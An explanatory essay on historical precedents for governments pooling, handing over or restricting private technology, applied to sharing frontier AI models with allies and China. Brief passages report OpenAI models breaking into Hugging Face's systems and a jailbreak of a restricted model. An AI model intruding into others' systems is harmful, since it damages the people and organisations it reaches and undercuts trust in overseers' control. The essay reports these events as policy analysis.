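Governments obtained private technology, and sometimes gave it to other countries, long before AI. The closest precedent for a president who wants to share a company's AI model is probably the jet engine that Britain passed to the United States in 1941. But the British government held rights in the engine from the start, and the company that developed it depended on government contracts.

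### Pooling aircraft and radio patents

In early 1917 the United States was about to enter the First World War with very few military aircraft. The Wright-Martin company owned the Wright brothers' patent on controlling an aircraft in flight, which courts had upheld in 1913 and 1914. Its competitor Curtiss owned other important patents. Wright-Martin wanted a 5 percent royalty from other manufacturers.

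On 23 March the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal research body, proposed a patent pool, in which every member could use the other members' patents for a set fee. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, the committee suggested a royalty of 1.25 percent of an aircraft's price instead of 5 percent, or $125 instead of $500 on a $10,000 aircraft. When the manufacturers resisted, the committee promised them more orders and threatened to take the patents by eminent domain. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars.

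An association of manufacturers began running the pool on 24 July, and the pool soon contained nearly 200 patents, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*. The government never owned the patents. It used a threat and a large budget to get the companies to license them to one another, and the patent holders accepted a lower rate in return for a much bigger market.

*Patent Wars Sidebar* summarises research disputing the usual account that the pool ended a deadlock between Wright and Curtiss that had kept the country from building aircraft. Production, patents and investment were all rising before 1917, European manufacturers typically paid more than 5 percent, and American companies kept telling the government that they could fill larger orders if it placed them. If this is right, the pool helped the government mainly by lowering the price.

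The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) began with an attempt to stop a sale abroad. After the First World War, the British Marconi company wanted exclusive use of the Alexanderson alternator, a powerful long-distance radio transmitter made by the American company General Electric. According to a Navy history on the website United States Early Radio History, Marconi offered $3,048,000 for 24 transmitters and later added $1 million towards development costs. The news alarmed Josephus Daniels, the Navy secretary, who was campaigning for government ownership of radio at the time.

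Daniels didn't get government ownership. In mid-1919 officials put heavy pressure on Marconi's American branch, whose owners and managers were largely British, to sell its business to an American company. They persuaded General Electric to buy it. General Electric set up RCA for this purpose on 17 October 1919, and within a month RCA owned the branch's assets. According to *RCA Corporation*, the telephone company AT&T bought into RCA a year later and licensed its patents to it. RCA, which had been created to buy out a foreign owner, thus became a pool of rival companies' patents.

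The government stopped a sale and directed a purchase, mostly by persuasion. The British owners were paid for a business they hadn't planned to sell, and the transmitters stayed under American control. Persuasion was easier because General Electric made the transmitter and could afford to buy its competitor, so officials needed only one American company to agree.

Companies that pool technology at a government's request may face an antitrust suit from a later administration. In 1932 RCA's corporate partners had to give up their shares to settle a federal antitrust case. In 1965 the government sued the aircraft association it had helped to create, according to SNAC's *Manufacturers Aircraft Association*, and the pool closed ten years later. If a president asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to combine their research, their lawyers would probably want Congress to protect the companies from such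 a lawsuit first.

### British radar and the jet engine

The cavity magnetron is a small device that produces powerful microwaves, which made it possible to fit accurate radar into aircraft. The physicists John Randall and Henry Boot invented it at the University of Birmingham, but their version gave little power when it ran continuously, and it needed a laboratory electromagnet. Staff at the General Electric Company (GEC), a private British firm unrelated to the American General Electric, made it usable. The IET, a professional body for engineers, says GEC's staff first heard of the device in April 1940 and tested a sealed, high-power version with a permanent magnet on 29 June.

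That autumn a team under the scientist Sir Henry Tizard took one of GEC's magnetrons to the United States, along with blueprints and prototypes of other inventions. Evanson explains in *The Tizard Mission* that Britain wanted help with the war in return. This was more than a year before the attack on Pearl Harbor, and nobody knew whether the Americans would join the war. Brittain notes in *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* that the British hesitated at first to reveal the magnetron's design.

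The Americans developed microwave radar from the cavity magnetron. *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* (Redhead, 2001) quotes an official American historian who called the magnetron "the most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores". Britain used its power to hand over the technology, and it didn't have to overcome an unwilling owner, because GEC was working to urgent military orders.

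The United States was also unusually well placed to use the technology. It had large laboratories and an electronics industry that the war hadn't damaged, and Tizard brought scientists and engineers who could explain the technology.

#### Power Jets

Frank Whittle invented a jet engine while serving as a Royal Air Force officer, and private investors helped set up a company, Power Jets, in 1936 to develop it. According to Hansard (1944), the record of British parliamentary debates, Whittle needed the air minister's consent to transfer any of his rights to the invention, and the Crown could use it for free.

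The government could therefore share the engine without first taking over the company. According to Fandom's *Power Jets W.1*, the American general Henry Arnold visited England in 1941 and arranged for an engine, the W.1X, to go to the United States with drawings of the more powerful W.2B. General Electric developed its own engine from the W.1X, and by April 1943 it was producing 1,650 pounds of thrust. That spring, the W.2B passed a 100-hour test at Rolls-Royce at 1,600 pounds. The Americans had caught up on thrust in about two years, though thrust is only one measure of an engine.

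In October 1943 Sir Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production, told Whittle that the government would nationalise Power Jets but none of the other companies working on jets. According to *Power Jets a brief resumé*, on a website devoted to Whittle, the Treasury wouldn't pay more than £100,000 at first. The ministry later offered £135,000 and refused to let an arbitrator set the price. The directors reluctantly accepted the offer in January 1944. Whittle, who had earlier offered to surrender his shares to the ministry, got none of the money, but an official commission awarded him £100,000 in 1948.

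Cripps told Parliament that the country needed a permanent state research centre for jet engines and other gas turbines (Hansard 1944). Its results would go to the private companies in the field, which already worked under government contracts and mostly in government-supplied facilities. An MP complained that many small shareholders thought the terms unfair, and asked whether "bigger combines" with important inventions could expect the same treatment (Hansard 1944).

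The plan resembles the national AI laboratories that Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose. By 1946 the state had turned Power Jets into a research establishment that wouldn't build engines for sale, and Whittle and many of the engineers resigned, which is the kind of loss that worries critics of such takeovers. The resignations did limited damage to Britain's lead in jets because Rolls-Royce and de Havilland were still private and still building jet engines.

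### Selling the Nene to the Soviet Union

Two years after it nationalised Power Jets, the British government let Rolls-Royce sell jet engines to the Soviet Union. It approved ten Nenes in September 1946 and 15 more in March 1947, according to Hansard (1948). The Soviet Union also bought 30 Derwents, a smaller engine, bringing the total to 55.

No minister seems to have seen the sale of Rolls-Royce's Nene engine as sharing a national lead. A junior minister explained that the engine had moved from the secret list to the open list in the normal way once it reached a certain stage of development, and that refusing a licence would have gone against general export policy (Hansard, 1948). Rolls-Royce wanted the sale, and the state used its licensing power only to approve it.

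Soviet engineers copied the Nene. According to FlightGlobal, they had a prototype of the MiG-15 fighter with the British engine by July 1948, and the aircraft was in service by October 1949. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Russian VK-1 Jet* describes the production version's engine, the VK-1, as a Nene with larger combustion chambers and turbine blades. MiG-15s later fought American and other United Nations forces in Korea.

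British officials later estimated how much the sale had shortened Britain's lead, which is rare in such cases. According to FlightGlobal's account of a parliamentary debate, the Ministry of Supply thought Britain was about five years ahead of the Soviet Union in jet engines in 1946 and that the sale had cut that lead by about two years. The estimate may be high because a Conservative ministry was judging a Labour government's decision, but even a one-year loss would be large for a sale of 55 engines.

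Rolls-Royce received no royalties on the copies. In 1977 an MP asked what it was owed for 100,000 engines that the Soviet Union had supposedly pirated and sold to 21 air forces. The government replied that the events long predated the current Rolls-Royce company and weren't its responsibility (Hansard, 1977). An AI developer that licensed its weights to a foreign government would have as little chance of collecting royalties if that government copied them.

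### Dutch and Taiwanese limits on chip technology

The American and Dutch governments now restrict technology on which nearly all advanced AI depends. ASML, a private Dutch company, is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. In September 2023 it also began requiring export licences for the more advanced models of an older type, ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, and added more models a year later.

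The Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences, but the United States also has power over the company's lead because its machines contain American technology, including a light source developed in San Diego. ASML gets no compensation for the sales it loses. It continued to sell older machines to China, and Chinese customers provided more than a third of its revenue in 2024.

The licences stop shipments of machines but don't stop engineers from changing jobs. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that hadn't yet produced working chips.

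Taiwan restricts where TSMC may use its most advanced production methods. Officials said in late 2025 that TSMC's factories abroad must stay two generations behind its most advanced ones in Taiwan. The government has this power because it must approve large foreign investments, not because a state fund owns about 6 percent of TSMC.

It is hard to tell how much this rule changes, because TSMC has its own reason to start each new process in Taiwan, where most of its research engineers work. But the rule matters when the United States asks for more advanced production in Arizona, because TSMC can't agree to that on its own. Taiwan can enforce the rule fairly easily, since a chip factory takes years to build and nobody can hide one. Officials would find it much harder to make sure that no copy of a model's weights had left the country.

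### How Beijing controls its private AI companies

Beijing has more ways to influence its AI companies than any of these governments had in peacetime. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists several, including cybersecurity reviews, data rules, compulsory model registration, state purchasing and allocating computing power. The essay argues that Beijing has little need to own the companies, and that a takeover could drive away engineers and slow the work. It predicts that even in a crisis Beijing would start with tighter licensing and limits on foreign access to models.

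#### The Manus order

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or booking travel. The company started in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut back its Chinese staff. Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December 2025 for about $2 billion. On 27 April 2026, China's main economic planning agency prohibited the investment and told the parties to undo it in a one-line statement (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

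By then Meta had owned Manus for four months, and Manus's employees had joined Meta's AI team (Gordon, 2026). But Beijing had leverage over the founders, who were reportedly unable to leave China after regulators summoned them (The Independent, *Meta’s $2bn deal to buy AI startup Manus is blocked by China*, 2026).

In July, Tencent was negotiating to lead a group of Chinese investors that would buy Manus back for about what Meta had paid. In August, Manus announced that it would operate independently again (Zhang, 2026, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*). Huxiu's *Manus 16个月* (2026) argues that the reversal was incomplete because Meta had already connected Manus to its advertising business and seen how an AI agent performs on a very large platform.

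The order shows that Beijing can stop a foreign purchase even when the company has moved abroad and the sale is complete. It is weaker evidence of how Beijing would treat a frontier developer. Manus launched its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so Meta was buying a product and a team more than model weights.

#### Travel by AI staff

China also restricts foreign travel by some people with technical know-how. Since early 2026, leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to go abroad. In September, officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg couldn't establish whether the requirement covers every restricted employee's family.

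Exit rules that took effect on 15 September give part of this policy a clearer legal basis. The rules let officials stop citizens from leaving China if those citizens have broken export or technology-transfer rules in a way that could harm the country's industrial or technological security.

The American government has no comparable way to keep an OpenAI researcher from moving to London. The Chinese approach may backfire, though. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's point that ambitious specialists may now feel they have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. If the best graduates go to California before the government considers them important enough to restrict, the policy will have driven away some of the people it was meant to keep.

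InternetUA also mentions a reported investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot by China's internet regulator, on suspicion of forwarding users' requests to Claude. Forwarding exposes Chinese users' data, so Beijing may have its own reasons to limit some of the distillation that Washington complains about.

#### Open-weight models and other exports

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The Ministry of Commerce's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), asked for public comments by 15 November. But it required companies to register exports of the listed technologies immediately, including transfers already under way, and to name the foreign recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. A company must also register if a foreigner is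 about to take control of the owner of such a technology, which would cover another deal like the one for Manus.

The draft treats a large model as sensitive if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, if it has more than two trillion parameters or if its abilities rank in the world's top ten. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV for these criteria. President Biden's 2023 reporting rule used the same figure for training calculations. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the parameter limit.

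*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that open-weight models that are already public fall outside the controls and that new ones qualify for automatic licences. It cites a ministry spokesperson, who said this would let companies release new models almost as soon as they report them. The CCTV-linked account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received the right to publish and license models abroad. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 19 days after registration began.

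The exceptions are strict where Beijing sees a security risk. The draft would ban exports of AI that writes and alters malicious code, and of models trained on what China classifies as core data. Companies would also need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers, but customers abroad could use the same model over the internet without one. Washington's June order on Anthropic took the opposite approach to remote use.

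Beijing may tighten these rules later. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The registration system would make such a limit easier to introduce, because officials would already know what each company planned to send abroad and to whom.

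The spokesperson also promised that the draft would make exports easier for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted, when they need the technology for joint projects. This would let Beijing favour friendly countries, although a Chinese licence, like an American one, allows an export but doesn't require it.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

The cases differ in who held the technology and in what the state did with it:

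| Case | Holder | Power the state used | What the holder received | What went abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft patents, 1917 | Wright-Martin, Curtiss and others | Directed them to license each other | Lower royalties, large orders | Nothing |
| RCA, 1919 | General Electric and American Marconi | Stopped one sale, directed another | A price for Marconi's American business | Nothing |
| Magnetron, 1940 | GEC and the inventors | Handed it over | Wartime contracts for GEC | A working device and experts |
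| Whittle's engine, 1941–44 | Power Jets | Handed it over, then owned the company | £135,000 | An engine and drawings |
| Nene, 1946–47 | Rolls-Royce | Permitted a sale | The price of the engines | 55 engines, counting Derwents |
| ASML, now | ASML | Stops exports to China | No compensation | Older machines |
| TSMC, now | TSMC | Limits production abroad | No compensation | Older processes |
| Manus, 2026 | Meta | Undid a purchase | About $2 billion, as negotiated in July | Staff experience and know-how |

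The two clear examples of a state handing over a technology, the magnetron and Whittle's engine, come from a war Britain might have lost. Power Jets and GEC depended on government orders, and their engineers had strong reasons to help. Anthropic, by contrast, has millions of other customers and turned down the Pentagon's terms. An American developer could also ask a court to set the price of a takeover, but the British ministry refused arbitration.

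Patents are also easier to pool than secrets. Patents are published, so Curtiss's engineers could read how the Wrights' invention worked and needed only permission to use it. If the leading AI developers pooled their algorithmic secrets, each would be telling its competitors things they didn't know, and it could not undo the disclosure.

A country can learn more from an engine than from a model's weights. Soviet engineers could take a Nene apart, measure each piece and learn to build a better one. A government with Claude's weights could run and adapt the model, but it would learn much less about the data and failed experiments that Anthropic used to make it.

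A state can control a technology most easily when one company holds it. The Dutch government can keep the newest lithography machines out of China by restricting ASML alone, and the US Navy had to persuade only General Electric to keep the alternator. Britain's jet industry was more like American AI, with several private companies close to the lead. Nationalising Power Jets gave the state a research centre, but much of the British lead was at Rolls-Royce. A president who took over one AI developer would likewise leave much of the American lead with other companies.

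AI models also become outdated much faster than jet engines. By the ministry's estimate, Britain still had about three years of its lead left after the Nene sale, and the copied engine was good enough for front-line fighters in Korea. The American lead in AI was only about four to eight months in late 2026. Cripps told Whittle about the nationalisation in October 1943, and the shareholders still hadn't voted on it in late April 1944. If Congress took over an AI developer at that speed, a Chinese company could match the developer's best model before the government owned it.

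## Offers to share AI, and whether a government could deliver

An offer to share AI could mean giving another country the use of a model, its weights, the methods for training it, computing power, safety findings, or a say in decisions. The US government could deliver some of these within days, but for others it would need companies that may not want to help.

| What the other country gets | Who must agree | Power the state needs | Can the giver take it back? |
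|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model | The developer and its cloud supplier | Hand over, if the developer is unwilling | Yes, within a day |
| Weights | The developer's board, perhaps investors with rights to the model | Hand over | No |
| Training methods | The developer and its researchers | Direct and hand over | No |
| Computing power | The chip seller or data-centre owner | Stop, by granting or refusing licences | Only rented capacity |
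| Safety findings | Whoever made them | See, then hand over | No |
| A say in decisions | The developer's board, or the state where it already decides | Direct or stop | Usually |

Developers object least to sharing the use of a model, because selling access is their business. If a Canadian ministry wants Claude, Washington usually only has to let Anthropic sell it. Washington would need the power to make Anthropic provide access only if the company refused the customer or had too little capacity for everyone.

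Training methods are harder to share. Engineers would have to explain them, probably for months, as Tizard's team explained British radar in 1940. A reluctant engineer could leave out an essential detail.

Computing power is the part of AI that the US government controls most, since it already restricts which chips Nvidia may sell to China. A president could share more computing power by licensing more chip sales. Nvidia would presumably gladly fill the orders. Anthropic, which supports strict limits on chip exports, would object but couldn't stop the shipments.

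A president can offer other governments a say only in decisions where the US government has one itself. For four days in June 2026, Commerce Department officials chose which organisations could use Mythos 5. They could have let the British or Japanese government help make that choice, but they couldn't have offered either one a vote on what Anthropic trains next.

### Offers to allies

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI exports programme. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government supports the packages it selects with financing and diplomacy. Companies choose whether to take part, and customers pay them. The programme doesn't require companies to hand over model weights or training methods.

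Developers have mostly decided who gets access to the most restricted models. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software, according to The Cairo Review. In September 2026, OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has compared a Chinese model with Mythos 5, so at least one allied government has had some access for testing, though this is far more limited than using the model to defend a power grid.

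The US government's clearest intervention in allied access was the June export order, which cut off businesses and government users in allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that these users got no warning and had no contractual remedy. By Anthropic's account, the exemptions two weeks later went to American organisations, so being an ally didn't get a foreign government its access back any sooner.

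### How other countries respond to their dependence

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in England, call the United States and China producer states and all other countries dependent states, though some are more dependent than others. The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that could train a leading model for $1 billion today would need between $8 billion and $43 billion to do so three years from now.

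They therefore advise smaller countries to aim for control over how and where they run models, and to leave frontier training to others. A government can run models on its own servers, train its own specialists, pool resources with neighbours, keep an open-weight model in reserve and negotiate guarantees of access.

An access guarantee would have to come from the US government as well as the developer, because a company can't promise to ignore an is-informed letter. The government would be promising not to use a power it has, and officials would surely want an exception for emergencies. They regarded the June jailbreak as an emergency, so a guarantee with that exception wouldn't have protected anyone's access in June.

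An open-weight model on a country's own servers is safer in this respect, because nobody abroad can switch it off. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, gave the UN Security Council an example in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. Delangue's team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used an open model from China. The example is a good one, though Delangue has an interest in the point because his company hosts open models.

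A country that relies on Chinese models to escape US control may face US pressure for doing so. China could also stop publishing its best models.

China is already courting countries that worry about American control. In July it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to the developing world as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The Cairo Review warns that Chinese open models become more attractive each time Washington gains more influence over American ones. If so, the June order made any later American offer of access less valuable.

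Few countries face an urgent danger yet. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most successful intrusions still result from basic security failings, so for now many governments would probably gain more from updating their software than from guaranteed access to Mythos.

### Talks with China

A dialogue between the United States and China on governing frontier models was under discussion when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in mid-May 2026. The Cairo Review attributes the discussion mainly to Mythos. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, suggested that the United States could use its lead to build a global body for safer AI, possibly including China. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

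A body of that kind would mostly share safety findings and give members a say in decisions. The nuclear agency also helps its members use peaceful nuclear technology, so China might expect some access to American AI in return for joining. Lehane could promise OpenAI's help with that but not Anthropic's or Google's. The Cairo Review still considers the suggestion important, because if Washington treats AI only as something to keep from China, Beijing will see every safety standard as a possible way to shut it out.

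On 20 September the talks turned to a smaller proposal. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Loosening those controls was one of Xi's main requests that week.

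Trump's public position was much less cooperative. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and wrote before meeting Xi, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Yet during Xi's state visit, from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this agreement as one of the visit's eight outcomes.

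None of the eight outcomes gives either country a model, weights, training methods or chips. The governments would share safety information through the incident channel, and a country probably loses less by sharing that than any of the others. But even this depends on the companies. If an American model broke into a Chinese bank during a test, the Treasury could warn Beijing only after the developer had noticed and told someone in Washington. By mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

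Accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are hard to reconcile. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports an agreement. But *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Both reports could be right if the guardrails would bind only the two countries. BigGo Finance is, however, a weak source for such an important agreement. It also reports that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting.

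The United States has offered China information and talks, but not the additional computing power China wants. Washington directly controls exports of the chips that provide this power, and allowing more of them would require less help from the leading AI developers than sharing their models would.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The best recent example of a government passing on something from private AI companies concerns cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. Both companies told the US government promptly and consulted officials on what to disclose and when.

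The public learned of this over several days, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, and Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, recount:

- On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. This was unrelated research, but it added to the confusion that followed.

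- On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant cryptography. It cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to it. In another statement that day, the NSA and two other US bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the call to move faster.

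- On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. The centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse referred questions about who had made it to the NSA.

- On 5 December the two companies identified themselves. They named no algorithm and said they wouldn't publish their methods.

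The different tones of the two American notices left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply. The joint statement was partly an attempt to calm people.

No public evidence suggests that the government had to order either company to report its findings or keep them secret. Officials can't ordinarily classify a discovery that a company makes on its own, so either company could probably have published. Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) in July, which described new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. Those attacks didn't affect any system in use, but publication in December could have helped attackers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the companies had committed to act responsibly when they joined the White House accord in September. They also had good reason to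 keep quiet because their own systems used the vulnerable cryptography.

#### Why findings are easier to share than models

A mathematical finding is much easier to share than a model. Washington could describe the weakness to London without sending weights, chips or engineers. Once the companies had reported it, the government didn't need them to build anything. Of the five powers, sharing the finding mostly required the power to see, which the government had because the companies cooperated.

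Britain received a result, however, without the means to find the next one. If a later model finds another weakness, British officials will again depend on an American company to report it to Washington and on Washington to tell them. Washington also decides how much an ally learns. It is unclear from Whitehouse's remarks whether Britain received the full method or only enough to assess the threat.

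The responses also differed in speed. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines weren't optional. British officials may consider the danger less urgent, or they may know that hospitals and ministries can't change their systems as quickly as a software company.

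A finding like this doesn't stay exclusive for long. Two companies made their discoveries separately within months of each other, so a third could probably do the same. The joint statement also says that laboratories outside the United States are doing research. If Chinese developers are four to eight months behind, one of them might find the weaknesses during 2027. A private warning to an ally is therefore most valuable in the first few months.

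Competition made the secret harder to keep, because one company couldn't protect it alone. But it also meant that if Anthropic had been slow to report the problem, officials in Washington could still have learned about it from OpenAI.

The case also suggests a way to share safety knowledge with a rival. The public advice to adopt the newer standards helps a Chinese bank as much as an American one, without describing the weakness. Chinese officials might still wonder how long the US government knew before it warned anyone, since the NSA attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

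### Promises to a rival state

A single finding is easy to deliver, but a president who wanted a lasting concession from China would probably have to promise something over several years, such as regular access to new models or limits on American training. Beijing would have to judge whether the companies, the courts and the next president would all let that promise stand.

#### Sharing and restraint

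Rivalry between American companies affects a promise to share AI differently from a promise to hold it back. If the US government promised China continuing access to Anthropic's best model and OpenAI then moved slightly ahead, China would still have most of what it bargained for. The loss would be serious only if a company outside the deal pulled far ahead.

Suppose instead that Washington promised that no American company would train a model above a certain size for a year. A single company that trained one anyway would break the promise. It would also gain an advantage over the American rivals that had complied, so they might soon stop complying too.

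#### How long a deal might last

Each additional company adds another way for a promise of restraint to fail. Let g be the monthly chance that a court or a president ends the deal, and f the monthly chance that any one company breaks it. With n companies, and small, independent risks,

expected life of the deal ≈ 1/(g + nf) months

If the political risk and the risk from each company were both 1 percent a month, an invented figure, the deal would last about 50 months on average with one company, 25 with three and 14 with six. Merging the companies wouldn't remove the political risk. Even with no risk from companies, the deal would last 100 months on average, or 25 if the political risk were 4 percent a month.

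The political risk doesn't look small, given how soon Biden's reporting rule and the June export order ended. If a deal rested on an executive order, whoever takes office in January 2029 could end it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think new chip restrictions and shifting politics in Washington could already strain the current détente. A treaty would be harder to undo, but it would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

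China could reduce its risk by making one concession for each month of access, so that it would lose at most one month's concession if the deal broke down. This works for access to a model or rented computing power, which an American company can supply month by month. It works badly for model weights, because once China had a copy, the risk would shift to the United States, which couldn't take the copy back if China stopped making concessions.

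#### Checking several companies

Beijing would also have to check whether American companies were keeping a promise of restraint. Watching product launches wouldn't be enough, because companies don't release all their models.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a way to check a data centre's chips for training runs that the company hasn't reported. An auditor sends a mathematical challenge to a random sample of the chips. If a chip doesn't return a solution in time, it may be in use for such a run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is calculating, so the company can keep its methods secret.

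With a system like that, the number of companies would matter less than the number of large data centres, which would stay much the same if the companies merged. Belfield expects that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies worldwide. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers. The method wouldn't catch a company that improved its models through better research without unusual use of chips, and somebody would have to make sure that no data centre was missing from the list.

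Washington would want the same checks in China. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that mistrust and accusations of AI theft already hinder much smaller steps. Beijing can command its developers more easily than Washington can, so it could carry out its promises more easily, though this doesn't necessarily make them more credible.

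#### What the state and the companies could add

The American government could pressure a company that stayed outside a deal by refusing it licences for controlled exports or no longer buying its products. Losing foreign customers would be expensive for a developer with tens of billions of dollars in computing bills. But these measures might not stop the company from training models for American customers, so the government could more credibly promise to keep American AI from a third country than to stop companies from building it.

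The power to block also gives a president something to trade. The US government could loosen its chip controls step by step as China kept its side of a bargain, and tighten them again if it didn't. China would keep the chips it had already received, but those would become outdated, and the next generation would still need a licence.

Some of the companies want an agreement. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council to begin with commitments that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He proposed that governments then build a global alert system and ways to verify one another's commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting and said that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. An agreement that bound everyone would let a cautious company slow down without losing customers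 to its rivals.

They are interested in common rules but not in giving away their models. Anthropic has spent much of 2026 trying to keep Chinese developers from copying Claude. Roytburg adds that the testing they favour would be easiest for a few rich companies to afford, and that American technology companies aren't united behind them.

Voluntary agreement has gone as far as the White House accord of 29 September, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). A president can therefore get most of the leading American companies to sign the same document. But its commitments concern internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its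 terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Beijing would be unwise to make a large concession in return for a similar document.

### Two designs for a joint project

Two proposals try to make sharing more dependable by changing who develops frontier AI. Both would start with allies.

#### An allied public-private partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies work with private companies to build frontier models at highly secure facilities. The project would start with an agreed pilot and increase investment if the pilot went well. Later it would absorb the remaining frontier projects, and its members would make agreements with adversaries only after that.

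Access to advanced chips would be the main incentive to join. Belfield pairs the project with an international inspection agency and a rule that only countries with certified AI regulation may import the best chips. The incentive is sensible because the United States and its allies already control the supply of chips and the machines that make them.

The plan is weakest at the step from pilot to full project. Belfield expected frontier training to become too expensive for almost any company, with total investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. That would have given companies a reason to accept public money. But Anthropic's computing contracts and record share sale suggest that the leading companies can still raise such sums privately. A company that can fund itself has little need to join. While several such companies stay outside, the partnership can't promise a rival that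 American development will slow.

Starting with a pilot requires only one willing company and a few governments, and the pilot could show whether allied officials can share a model without leaking it. If it failed, the rest of the industry would carry on as before.

#### Forethought's international project

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out a more detailed and more drastic plan, modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential for making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would own the results.

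Member countries would forbid anyone outside the project to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without its approval. No company in those countries could then legally stay outside the project or overtake the others.

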